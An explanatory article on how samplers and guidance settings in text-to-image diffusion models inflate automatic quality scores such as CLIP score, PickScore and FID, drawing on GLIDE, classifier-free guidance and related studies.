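# How sampling methods inflate automatic quality scores for text-to-image models

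## Samplers, automatic scores and what it means to game a score

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and FLUX turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture. People who build or modify these models need to know which version makes better pictures. Asking human judges is slow and expensive, so research papers rely heavily on automatic scores, which are numbers a program computes from the images and usually their prompts.

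That number depends on both the trained model and the sampler, the procedure that turns random noise into an image while the model's weights stay fixed. Two samplers can produce quite different pictures from the same weights. Changing the sampler sometimes raises a score by improving the pictures. Gaming a score means raising it while the pictures stay the same or get worse. The term doesn't imply intent, since most of the known cases began as ordinary attempts to improve images.

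### How a diffusion model draws an image

Nearly all the models in question are diffusion models. During training, a random amount of Gaussian noise goes into each training image, and a neural network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and the prompt. Write x₀ for the clean image, ε for the noise and x_t for the mixture at step t:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The factor α_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step, where the image has hardly any noise, to nearly 0 at the last step, T, where it is almost all noise. Training minimizes the squared difference between the noise ε and the network's prediction of it, ε_θ(x_t, c), where c is the prompt.

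Drawing an image runs the other way. The sampler starts from pure noise, x_T. At every step it runs the network, subtracts the predicted noise to get a rough estimate of the finished picture, and mixes a smaller dose of noise back in. For DDIM, a widely used sampler, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-Z Sampling*, write the two operations as

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ) / √α_t

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε_θ

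DDIM always produces the same picture from the same starting noise. The older DDPM sampler adds fresh random noise at each step, so its picture can vary from run to run.

After training, the user of a text-to-image model still has to choose the starting noise (through a random seed), the number of sampling steps (50 is common), the update rule, and how strongly to push the image towards the prompt. They can also generate several images and keep one. Each of these choices can change a score without changing the model's weights, so a score that a paper reports for "the model" is a score for the model combined with these choices.

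The push towards the prompt needs a closer look, because much of the trouble with scores goes through it. Its standard form is classifier-free guidance (CFG), which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They blanked out the condition in a random share of the training examples (class labels in their case, prompts in text-to-image systems), so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. The sampler then runs the network twice per step and combines the results:

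ε̃ = ε_uncond + ω(ε_cond − ε_uncond)

Here ε_cond is the prediction with the prompt, ε_uncond is the prediction without it, and ω is the guidance scale. *Guidance Matters* (2026), a study of how guidance distorts evaluation, uses this notation. Ho and Salimans wrote the same rule as (1 + w)ε_cond − wε_uncond, so their w equals ω − 1. Anyone comparing guidance scales across papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

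Suppose an image has only two pixels, and at some step the network predicts noise of (0.2, 0.5) without the prompt and (0.4, 0.4) with it. The difference is (0.2, −0.1). At ω = 1, the rule returns the prediction with the prompt. At ω = 5.5, the ordinary setting for Stable Diffusion XL in *Guidance Matters*, it returns (1.3, −0.05), and at ω = 20 it returns (4.2, −1.5). The noise in training has a standard deviation of 1, so 4.2 is well outside the range the network normally predicts.

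Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect this extrapolation to help. It implies that the probability that prompt c belongs to a noisy image x_t is proportional to p(x_t | c) / p(x_t). If both predictions were exact, their difference would be, up to sign and scale, the gradient of that probability's logarithm. Raising ω would then favour images that clearly fit the prompt, with some loss of variety. Ho and Salimans note that a real network's outputs need not be the gradient of any function, so the argument motivates the rule but does not prove that it works.

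### The scores

Most of the scores are based on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a text into vectors of equal length. Its developers trained it on 400 million images and captions from the web to place each image's vector close to that of its own caption. The CLIP score of an image with vector v for a prompt with vector c is the cosine of the angle between them, v·c / (‖v‖‖c‖). *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed the measure for rating machine-written captions without human-written references. The captioning version is 2.5 · max(cos, 0), as *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) explains. Text-to-image researchers instead hold the prompt fixed and vary the image. The useful range is narrow. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) averaged the plain cosine over 1,000 images from each of six models, and all the averages lay between 0.20 and 0.28.

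The aesthetic score does not depend on the prompt. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder, trained to predict human ratings of photographs and generated images on a scale from 1 to 10.

Preference models go after the question of which picture a person would choose. Their makers show people two or more images for one prompt, record the choices, and train a network to give the preferred image the higher score. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected choices through a web application in which users wrote their own prompts, and used 583,747 examples to fine-tune CLIP-H, a large open version of CLIP. The score s is the inner product of the prompt's vector and the image's vector, times a constant. For two images with scores s₁ and s₂, the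 predicted chance that the user prefers the first is

p₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

and training pulls p₁ towards 1 if the user chose that image, towards 0 if the user chose the other, and towards one half for a tie. A lead of one point therefore amounts to a predicted preference of 73 per cent.

HPSv2 was trained in nearly the same way, with different annotators and images. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to rank groups of four images, some of them real photographs. The training set has 107,515 groups, each with six possible pairs, which gives 645,090 comparisons. The network is again a CLIP ViT-H/14, and the published score is the similarity of the two vectors times 100.

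Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, another image–text model. It combines image and text features inside the network and returns a single number f, rather than comparing two finished vectors. Annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, which gave 136,892 pairs. The loss for each pair is −log σ(f(preferred) − f(other)), where σ is the logistic function. The σ term is the same two-image probability as PickScore's in other notation, so these models differ far more in their networks and data than in their training objective.

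Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built *HPSv3*, the newest of the group, by replacing CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model. It returns a mean and a spread for each image to allow for annotators who disagree or make mistakes. The researchers count 1.17 million comparisons in their dataset but also report training on 1.5 million pairs.

Two older scores judge a whole set of images and cannot rank single pictures. Both rely on Inception, a network that sorts photographs into the classes of the ImageNet collection. The Inception Score compares the class probabilities for each image, p(y | x), with their average over the set, p(y):

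IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. The score is high when Inception classifies each picture confidently and the pictures spread over many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses the network's internal features. It summarises the features of the generated set by a mean μ_g and a covariance matrix Σ_g, does the same for a set of real images, and takes the distance between the two bell-shaped distributions:

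FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2) )

Lower is better.

| Score | What it judges | Uses the prompt | Underlying network | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | one image | yes | CLIP | web captions |
| Aesthetic score | one image | no | CLIP (ViT-L/14) | ratings from 1 to 10 |
| PickScore | one image | yes | CLIP (ViT-H/14) | choices by app users |
| HPSv2 | one image | yes | CLIP (ViT-H/14) | rankings by annotators |
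| ImageReward | one image | yes | BLIP | rankings by annotators |
| HPSv3 | one image | yes | Qwen2-VL-7B | choices by annotators and Midjourney users |
| Inception Score | a set | no | Inception | ImageNet classes |
| FID | a set, against real images | no | Inception | ImageNet classes |

Two scores that agree may not be independent evidence of quality, because the models behind them can share origins. PickScore and HPSv2 started from the same kind of CLIP network, so a visual quirk that raises one may well raise the other. ImageReward and HPSv3 use different networks, but they are not fully independent either. Ma and colleagues built the HPSv3 dataset by extending the one behind HPSv2, and all the preference models learned from people who may share tastes, such as a liking for bright colour.

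### Quality plus error

Mao and colleagues put the underlying problem compactly. An image x has some quality Q(x, c) for a prompt c, which nobody can calculate, and a scorer R(x, c) stands in for it. Call the difference E, and

R(x, c) = Q(x, c) + E(x, c)

with Q expressed on the scale of R. If a new sampler replaces an old one, the averages shift by ΔR = ΔQ + ΔE. A paper that reports only the score reports ΔR, and the same rise is compatible with a large gain in quality, with no gain, or with a loss that a larger error covers up.

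A score can be accurate on ordinary images and still fail when a sampler pushes it upwards. Suppose E averages zero over the pictures that a model usually draws. A sampler that pushes R upwards still tends to land on pictures with a large E, because error raises R as effectively as quality does. A sampler that doesn't use R has no such tendency. For example, a picture of quality 6 with an error of +2 scores 8, which beats the 7 scored by a picture of quality 7 with no error.

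How much harm this does depends on the error. In the mildest case, Q and E vary independently across images and are normally distributed, with variances s_Q² and s_E². An image that scores one point above average is then, on average, s_Q² / (s_Q² + s_E²) points above average in quality. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in score is error on average, but expected quality still rises however strongly one selects for score. Stronger selection can make the images worse only if large errors are more common than large gains in quality, or if the error grows as quality falls. The second would happen if a score kept rising with colour saturation beyond the level people like. Raising a score past the point where quality stops improving is called over-optimisation. The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British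 monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

### Three routes to a higher score

A sampler can follow the score's gradient. CLIP and similar models are differentiable, so the sampler can compute which small changes to an image raise the score fastest and add a push in that direction to each denoising step. The push combines the gradients of Q and E, and with hundreds of thousands of pixel values to adjust, there are many ways to raise the score through the error, E. Attackers use the same calculation to fool image classifiers with changes too small to see.

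Classifier guidance steers a diffusion model with the gradient of an image classifier. Ho and Salimans asked whether it improved FID and the Inception Score merely because it acted as an adversarial attack on classifiers, since both scores use one. Their own later method, which uses no classifier gradient, reached a similar trade-off between the two scores. This is evidence against a purely adversarial explanation, but it doesn't rule out that some of the earlier gain was adversarial.

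Selection is a blunter method, in which the sampler draws several images, or several continuations of a half-finished one, and keeps whichever scores highest. A score used for selection or steering is called a verifier. Selection needs no gradient, so any score will work. A sampler that only picks among finished images can return only what the model could have drawn anyway, which limits the damage. Repeated selection loosens that limit. Ma and colleagues tested a procedure that picks the best candidate, adds noise to it, redraws it and picks again. When they used PickScore to choose, the examples they show are oversaturated. This observation rests on a handful of pictures, and they were arguing for their own score, HPSv3.

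The remaining route is to change a setting that the score rewards, without using the score while an image is being generated. *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2026) provides an everyday example. In a sweep of the method's guidance strength from 0.25 upwards, PickScore first rose and then fell, and the value chosen from the sweep, 0.75, became the default for Stable Diffusion XL. This is sensible practice, but PickScore is then no longer a held-out metric for that method, because a held-out metric must play no part in choosing, steering or tuning the images it judges.

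The best setting can also depend on the score. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) found that a constant guidance scale of 11.5 gave the best CLIP score. The best scale for recall, which measures how much of the variety of real images a generated set covers, was 1, the lowest value in the search. Tuning for one of these scores will therefore give a poor result on the other, and neither result shows which pictures people prefer.

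### Telling the explanations apart

A rise in R is a real improvement if ΔQ accounts for it, and gaming if ΔE does, because the sampler repeatedly produces some feature that the score overvalues. Over-fitting, by contrast, happens when someone tunes a method on particular prompts and seeds, and the gain fades on new ones even under the same score. Preference models can be over-fitted too. Wu and colleagues chose the training options of HPSv2 by its accuracy on their own test set, so its published accuracy there is probably slightly too high.

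Testing on new prompts and seeds reveals over-fitting but not gaming, because a systematic bias in the score inflates results just as much on new prompts. Detecting gaming requires a judge whose errors differ from those of the suspect score.

An experiment by Mao and colleagues shows what a held-out metric can contribute. Their sampler checks a score as the image takes shape, and when the score stops rising it returns to a noisier state and tries alternatives. They ran it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with each of five scores in charge, and measured the results with four. The gains over plain DDIM sampling on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, by subtraction from their figures, were:

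| Score in charge | Gain in HPSv2 | Gain in aesthetic score | Gain in PickScore | Gain in ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | +1.25 | −0.04 | +0.30 | +0.38 |
| HPSv2 | +2.05 | +0.07 | +0.38 | +0.31 |
| Aesthetic score | +0.95 | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.11 |
| PickScore | +2.17 | +0.11 | +1.02 | +0.40 |
| ImageReward | +2.00 | +0.06 | +0.35 | +0.94 |

Selecting on ImageReward raised it by 0.94, while selecting on any other score raised it by at most 0.40. PickScore and the aesthetic score show the same pattern. The extra gain may be error in the score, though some of it may reflect an aspect of quality that the other scores miss. HPSv2 is an exception, because selecting on PickScore raised it slightly more than selecting on HPSv2 itself. The two scores share a backbone, and the PickScore run also used about twice as much computation. Mao and colleagues take the nearly uniform gains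 on scores not used for selection as a sign that the images really improved. That seems only partly right to me, because some of the gain doesn't depend on selection. A baseline that adds noise and redraws without using any score raised HPSv2 by 0.66 and ImageReward by 0.13.

Accusations of over-optimisation need the same care. Mao and colleagues suspect that a rival search method, SOP, over-optimises ImageReward because it selects at every step. If so, SOP should score higher than their method on ImageReward and lower on other metrics. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the Pick-a-Pic prompts, it scored slightly lower on ImageReward (1.113 against 1.138) and slightly higher on PickScore (21.12 against 21.02). On Hunyuan-DiT, the differences were again small but in the opposite direction.

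No set of automatic scores can rule out a bias that all of them share, so the decisive evidence has to come from people comparing the images. Sometimes people do prefer the images that a change to the sampler produces. Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually preferred images that an early version of Stable Diffusion XL generated at a guidance scale of 9 to those it generated at a scale of 3. High guidance scales also tend to worsen FID, so in that range the setting people preferred would have scored worse on the most widely used metric of the time.

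## Steering images by CLIP's gradient: the GLIDE experiment of 2021

The most direct way to get a high CLIP score is to have the sampler follow CLIP's gradient as it generates the image, a method called CLIP guidance. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), a paper from OpenAI, compared this method with CFG, another way of pushing images towards the prompt, using a text-to-image diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters. CLIP guidance got better CLIP scores, but human judges preferred the images from CFG.

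### How CLIP guidance works

Each denoising step in GLIDE includes a random draw. The network supplies a mean μ and a covariance Σ for the next, slightly less noisy image, and the sampler draws that image from the corresponding bell-shaped distribution. CLIP guidance moves the mean before the draw:

μ̂(x_t | c) = μ(x_t | c) + s · Σ(x_t | c) · ∇( f(x_t) · g(c) )

Here f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders, so f(x_t) · g(c) is the similarity between the noisy image and the prompt. The gradient ∇ measures how fast that similarity rises with each pixel value. The sampler computes it by running CLIP on the noisy image and backpropagating through the image encoder. If one pixel value has a mean of 0.30, a variance of 0.01 and a gradient of 2, then s = 2 moves its mean to 0.34. The scales s and ω are not comparable because they multiply different quantities.

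The factor Σ comes from a short calculation. Suppose the aim is to make images with a high CLIP similarity more likely, by multiplying the model's distribution for the next image by exp(s · f · g). Close to μ, the similarity is roughly a straight line with some slope v. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the new density is then

−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + s · vᵀ(x − μ)

Completing the square gives a Gaussian with the same covariance and mean μ + sΣv. This is the guidance formula, except that GLIDE evaluates the gradient at x_t. A sampler with CLIP guidance therefore favours images with high CLIP similarity by design.

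The public CLIP models were trained on clean images, but a sampler's early images are mostly noise. Programmers who steered diffusion models with public CLIP had to add image augmentations and extra loss terms to get recognisable results. Nichol and colleagues instead trained a "noised CLIP" on images with the same kinds of noise as the sampler's. In a side-by-side comparison, they judged the samples it guided to be as good as those from the older method or better, without the augmentations and extra loss terms. The noised CLIP worked at 64×64 pixels, the size of GLIDE's first-stage images, which a second diffusion model enlarged to 256×256.

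### Why errors can pass from one CLIP to another

The researchers computed the CLIP score with a different network, the public ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, which had no part in steering the images. The score was still not a fully held-out metric, because the two networks had the same training objective and half of the noised CLIP's main training data came from the dataset used to train the public CLIP.

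A small change δ to an image changes its evaluation score R by about ∇R · δ. Under CLIP guidance, δ points along the gradient of the guiding network, adjusted by Σ. The score therefore rises whenever the gradients of the guiding and evaluating networks point partly the same way. This happens where both networks have learned what a corgi looks like, and also where both have learned the same mistake from the same captions.

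A later experiment without a diffusion model suggests that it matters how closely the CLIP that guides the images is related to the one that scores them. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) started from random pixels and followed the gradient of CLIP models that they had retrained to resist adversarial changes. They scored the match to the prompt with a ViT-B/32 CLIP. The generator built from the same architecture, ViT-B/32, had the highest similarity in their table, 34.5 (the cosine times 100), but a very poor FID of 68.3. A generator of the same size built from ConvNext reached a similarity of only 31.6 but had a much better FID of 34.8. Architecture may explain part of the gap in FID, since Ganz and Elad saw grid-like artefacts in the ViT images.

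Training on noisy images should have made GLIDE's guiding network harder to exploit than the public CLIP. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, proved a result about a guidance loss that never exceeds some value C. Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ yields a function whose slope is at most

C · √(2/π) / σ

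A limited slope means tiny changes to the image have a limited effect. The limit is 1.6C at σ = 0.5 but about 80C at σ = 0.01, so the guarantee weakens as the image becomes clean and its fine detail forms. Shen and colleagues also steered a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier trained only on clean images. The classifier's loss for the target class, "indigo bird", became low even in a run they counted as a failure.

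### The scores against the human judges

Nichol and colleagues generated 64×64 images for captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and raised the scale of each guidance method in turn. CFG was at least nearly as good as CLIP guidance throughout two of the trade-off curves, FID against the Inception Score and precision against recall. (Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones.) CLIP guidance did better on the curve of CLIP score against FID, where it raised the CLIP score much further than CFG could.

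The researchers suspected that CLIP guidance was "finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model", and they put the question to people. Each judge saw two 256×256 images and chose either the one that better matched the caption or the one that looked more photorealistic. A judge could also answer that neither was significantly better, which gave each method half a win. The researchers first used such judgements to find the best scale for each method, which was 3 for CFG and 2 for CLIP guidance. (The scale that gave CFG its best FID was only 1.5.) Then they collected 1,000 comparisons per question and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

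| Sampling method | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP guidance | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| CFG | 82.7 | 110.9 |

Only the differences between ratings matter. If two methods have ratings σ_i and σ_j, the expected win rate of the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((σ_j − σ_i)/400))

(The formula in the GLIDE paper has the two ratings the other way round, which would give the winners lower ratings and is presumably a misprint.) In photorealism, CFG leads CLIP guidance by 155.9 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 71 per cent. The same calculation for every pair gives:

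| Pairing | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| CFG against CLIP guidance | 71% | 62% |
| CFG against no guidance | 73% | 78% |
| CLIP guidance against no guidance | 52% | 69% |

These percentages count a tie as half a win, so judges may have chosen the CFG image in fewer than 71 per cent of comparisons.

In the bottom row, judges thought that CLIP-guided images fitted the caption better than unguided ones, even though the unguided model also received the caption. At least some of the rise in CLIP score therefore reflected a real improvement. The lead over CFG in CLIP score was false, however, because the score is supposed to measure caption match and judges thought that CFG's images matched the caption better. CLIP guidance gained almost nothing in photorealism over the unguided model, since 52 per cent is too close to an even split to count as an improvement if the 1,000 answers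 were spread over the three pairings.

### What remains unproven about GLIDE

The human test showed that the CLIP score had misranked the two methods, but not why. Adversarial patterns would explain the result, but so would a visible feature that CLIP overvalues, such as extra copies of the object in the prompt. Nichol and colleagues never isolated adversarial features in the images. Blurring the images slightly and scoring them again could help detect such features, since adversarial patterns are often fragile. If the advantage in CLIP score vanished while the pictures looked much the same, the adversarial explanation would be far stronger. Scoring the images with an image–text model from a different family would also help.

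The curves and the human judgements are also not directly comparable, because the curves describe 64×64 images over a range of guidance scales, while the judges saw enlarged images at one scale per method, chosen because people liked the results. At higher guidance scales, where the CLIP score could rise further, the gap between score and judgement may have been wider.

The closest thing to a controlled test concerns classifier guidance. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, argued that ordinary training teaches a classifier to answer correctly without making its gradients meaningful. They trained a second classifier adversarially, slightly altering a noisy image at each training step to fool the classifier and then teaching it to answer correctly anyway. They used each classifier, at its best guidance scale, to steer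 the same diffusion model from the same random seeds and generate images of 200 ImageNet classes.

In 61.5 per cent of the pairs, most judges who expressed a preference chose the image from the robust classifier, and in 31.5 per cent most chose the other image. Individual answers were closer, with 40.4 per cent for the robust classifier, 32.4 per cent for the ordinary one and the rest seeing no difference. The two methods had nearly the same FID, 2.85 for the robust classifier and 2.97 for the ordinary one (measured on 50,000 images each). The ordinary classifier had also been trained on noisy images, as GLIDE's noised CLIP had, so training on noise had evidently left room for better gradients. This supports the explanation that Nichol and colleagues proposed, though the experiment used class labels instead of written prompts and did not measure CLIP scores.

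### How little it takes to move a CLIP score

Ganz and Elad measured CLIP's weakness directly by attacking the scoring network. They used a benchmark for text-based image editing, in which a system receives a picture and a description of how it should look after the edit. The good images were edits by Imagic, a strong editing system. The bad ones were the unedited originals and pictures of pure noise. The attack could change each image within a budget of 2/255, which by the usual convention means that no colour value moves by more than two of its 255 steps. It tried to lower the scores of the good images and raise those of the bad ones:

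| Image | CLIP score before the attack | CLIP score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by Imagic | 0.3031 | 0.2053 |
| Unedited original | 0.2740 | 0.3547 |
| Pure noise | 0.2033 | 0.3037 |

After the attack, pure noise scored very slightly higher than the untouched edits, and the unedited originals scored much higher than both. With Ganz and Elad's retrained model, the scores changed by less than 0.01 and the edits still scored highest.

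Such small changes can raise the score substantially because they add up across many values. CLIP's ViT-B/32 takes in 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. Suppose each value runs from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and the score responds by an average of 0.0001 per unit of change in each value. If the response is linear, moving every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the score adds about 0.12, more than the 0.10 that the noise images gained.

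The attack is a harsher test than GLIDE's sampler. The attacker used the gradient of the scoring network itself, with nothing to keep the result looking natural. Nichol and colleagues' sampler used the gradient of a related network, while the diffusion model steered each image towards plausible pictures. The attack results therefore show how much error a CLIP score can contain, but not how much of that error CLIP guidance exploited.

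CLIP scores can also mislead without an adversarial attack. Ganz and Elad blended random noise into the Imagic edits, and ordinary CLIP gave the noisier versions higher scores, up to a blending weight of 0.45. (Their formula applies that weight to the picture, but their normalisation of the scores makes sense only if it applies to the noise.) *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation (2023)* reports a similar failure with ordinary generated images. Pictures from Stable Diffusion and from LAFITE, whose training relied on CLIP, scored higher than real MS-COCO photographs with their own captions, yet people rated the real photographs as the best match. Stable Diffusion's pictures did so without any optimisation in CLIP's feature space, so a score above that of real photographs is a warning sign but not proof of an adversarial attack.

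### Why CFG is different, and how far that protects it

Ho and Salimans argued that CFG cannot be a gradient attack on a classifier, since no classifier takes part and the direction of the push, ε_cond − ε_uncond, need not be the gradient of any function. A field of arrows v is such a gradient only if

∂v_i / ∂x_j = ∂v_j / ∂x_i

for every pair of coordinates i and j. The field v = (−x₂, x₁) fails this test, because the two derivatives are −1 and 1. Its arrows run in circles, and a score cannot rise all the way round a circle and return to its starting value. Nothing in the training of a diffusion network enforces the condition.

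"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" reports scores for 128×128 ImageNet images generated with 256 sampling steps at different guidance strengths (ω). Without guidance (ω = 1), the Inception Score, which is computed with a classifier, was 82 and FID was 7.27. FID was best at ω = 1.3, where it was 2.43 and the Inception Score was 158. At ω = 5, the Inception Score was 421, about five times its unguided value, but FID had worsened to 21.53.

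*Guidance as Variance Matching* adds evidence that CFG's benefit does not come from acting like a classifier. For a small ImageNet model, it separates the difference between the predictions with and without the label into information about the label and the model's own error. Applying guidance at high noise levels, where the difference was almost all label information, made FID worse. Applying it at lower levels, where the classifier-like signal was weakest and the difference was smaller than the model's own error, improved FID by 4 to 10 per cent.

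CFG can still inflate a score. To raise a score R, a step δ needs only a positive product ∇R · δ, and δ doesn't have to be the gradient of any function. But CFG has no information about the weaknesses of a particular scoring network. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 values, and a random direction in that many dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.009 with any given gradient. A sampler without access to the score is therefore very unlikely to produce the precise pixel patterns that an attack uses.

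Broad properties of an image are easier to change, and changing them requires no knowledge of any score. Ho and Salimans noticed that their strongly guided samples had saturated colours, and a score that overvalues saturation will rise with it. *Guidance Matters* found that HPSv2 and ImageReward favour large guidance scales. GLIDE's judges preferred CFG at a scale of 3 to no guidance on both questions, so the benefit was real at that setting, but Ho and Salimans's argument doesn't guarantee that it continues at higher ones. Choosing the scale with the best score can lead to those higher settings. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the scale with the best CLIP score was more than twice the published setting of 4.5. Tuning the guidance scale leaves much less room for exploiting a score than adjusting thousands of pixel values at every step, but it can still inflate the score if the score's error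 grows with the scale.

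## Raising the guidance scale

Anyone who uses a text-to-image model can improve most automatic scores by raising the guidance scale, ω, without developing a new method. The main exception is FID, which soon gets worse as ω increases. The scores change differently because a larger ω affects several properties of the images at once, and each score depends on a different mix of those properties.

### What a larger ω does to the images

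If the network's predictions were exact, the Bayes' rule argument for CFG would suggest that a sampler with guidance scale ω draws its images from

p_ω(x) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)^ω

Here p(x) is the distribution of images without a prompt, and p(c | x) is the probability that image x belongs to prompt c. At ω = 1 the formula gives the ordinary distribution of images for the prompt. At higher values, images that fit the prompt unusually well gain weight and all others lose it. Write f(x) for the logarithm of p(c | x). The average of f over the generated images then changes with ω at the rate

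d/dω E_ω[f] = Var_ω[f]

A variance is never negative, so the average fit to the prompt cannot fall as ω rises. The gains usually get smaller, though, because the images become more similar in how well they fit, which reduces the variance.

A real sampler follows this formula only roughly. *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (Pokle, Doucet and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) in which CFG could miss the intended distribution and move images towards "archetypes" of their class. The images become less varied in that case too.

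A toy example shows why FID falls and then rises as the guidance scale increases. Suppose an image is a single number, and the real images for some prompt have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's images for that prompt have the correct mean of 1, but their standard deviation is too large, at 1.2. Without the prompt, its images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. All three distributions are bell-shaped. In one dimension, the Fréchet distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. The prompt fit below is the average logarithm of p(x | c) / p(x), which equals f plus a constant.

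| ω | Mean | Standard deviation | Prompt fit | Fréchet distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.040 |
| 1.3 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.018 |
| 5.5 | 1.42 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.327 |
| 20 | 1.52 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.718 |

A little guidance removes the excess spread in the generated set and brings it closer to the real one. More guidance makes the generated set too narrow and shifts its centre, so the distance between the two sets grows. Prompt fit keeps rising as guidance increases, and CLIP score should rise with it as long as CLIP's measure of fit roughly matches the model's. CLIP score is calculated for each image separately, so it would not fall even if every image for a prompt came out the same.

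Oversaturation comes from the same extrapolation. The sampler's estimate of the finished picture is a linear function of the predicted noise, so CFG acts on the estimate exactly as it acts on the noise:

x̂₀(ω) = x̂₀(no prompt) + ω · [ x̂₀(prompt) − x̂₀(no prompt) ]

Suppose a pixel's redness can range from 0 to 1, and the network estimates it at 0.50 without a prompt and 0.60 with the prompt "a red apple". At ω = 5.5 the guided estimate is 1.05, just above the maximum, and at ω = 20 it is 2.50. Later steps can pull the value back, because the network makes a new prediction from the altered image, but not always far enough. Stable Diffusion does this arithmetic on a compressed code instead of on pixels, so the link to colour is less direct. Researchers have designed variants of CFG, such as Adaptive Projected Guidance, to counter the effect.

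### FID and CLIP score over a range of scales

Ho and Salimans's results for ImageNet followed this pattern. Pokle and colleagues provide a recent text-to-image example, from tests of two of their own models, with 740 million and 1.05 billion parameters, on COCO captions. In their version of the CFG formula, ω is one lower than it is here, so their standard setting of 7.5 appears below as 8.5. The table also shows three of their scores multiplied by 100, to match the usual scale.

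| Model | ω | FID | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 740 million | 1 | 27.65 | 27.42 | 4.79 | 25.47 | 19.97 |
| 740 million | 8.5 | 29.73 | 30.44 | 5.29 | 28.17 | 21.86 |
| 1.05 billion | 1 | 24.30 | 27.90 | 4.84 | 25.88 | 20.24 |
| 1.05 billion | 8.5 | 31.11 | 30.63 | 5.31 | 28.50 | 22.14 |

Every score computed on single images rose, and FID got worse. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of ω, because the researchers replaced the prediction without a prompt with one for a negative prompt, a list of faults such as "blurry" and "ugly". At ω = 1 that prediction cancels out of the formula. At ω = 8.5 the guidance pushed images more strongly towards the caption and also away from these faults, which may explain part of the gain in aesthetic score.

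The trade-off also depends on when the sampler applies guidance. For the smaller model, Pokle and colleagues tried a schedule from earlier work that applies strong guidance (13.5 in the notation used here) only in the middle of sampling. Tuned on COCO, this schedule gave an FID of 25.57, better than with no guidance, and a CLIP score of 30.32, almost as high as with constant guidance. Their own method, which uses a small network to learn a schedule, raised the CLIP score to 30.48 but worsened FID to 31.31. The network's training loss included CLIP score, so CLIP score is not a held-out metric for this method.

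*Guidance Matters* reports a sweep in finer steps, for Stable Diffusion XL on OneIG-Bench, a benchmark with its own prompts and separate marks for alignment with the prompt, diversity and other qualities. The marks at five of its ten settings were:

| ω | Alignment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.564 | 0.440 |
| 7 | 0.582 | 0.424 |
| 8 | 0.594 | 0.417 |
| 9 | 0.594 | 0.411 |
| 10 | 0.594 | 0.404 |

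By these measures, alignment with the prompt stopped improving at about ω = 8, while diversity fell with each increase in ω. Reasoning scores, however, continued to rise, from 0.205 at ω = 8 to 0.223 at ω = 10.

### Reporting each metric at its own best setting

If the best ω differs between metrics, researchers can improve every score they report by choosing a different ω for each one. GLIDE is an early and openly documented example. Nichol and colleagues reported an FID of 12.24 on COCO, compared with 26.94 for LAFITE and about 28 for the original DALL·E, with none of the models trained on COCO. They measured FID at ω = 1.5, the best scale for that metric, but used ω = 3 for the human comparisons. Each choice is reasonable in itself, but the images that the human judges preferred had a worse FID than 12.24.

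The guidance scale can affect ratings more than the model's size does. Nichol and colleagues trained a version of GLIDE with 300 million parameters, less than a tenth of the full size, and asked people to compare the two versions with and without CFG. The small model at ω = 4 had Elo ratings of 28.2 for photorealism and 70.9 for caption match, while the large model without guidance had −23.9 and −27.1. By the Elo formula, people would choose the small model's picture 57 per cent of the time for photorealism and 64 per cent for caption match. With guidance at ω = 3, the large model was well ahead, at 133.0 and 140.5. A test that used guidance only for the small model could therefore have ranked it above the large one.

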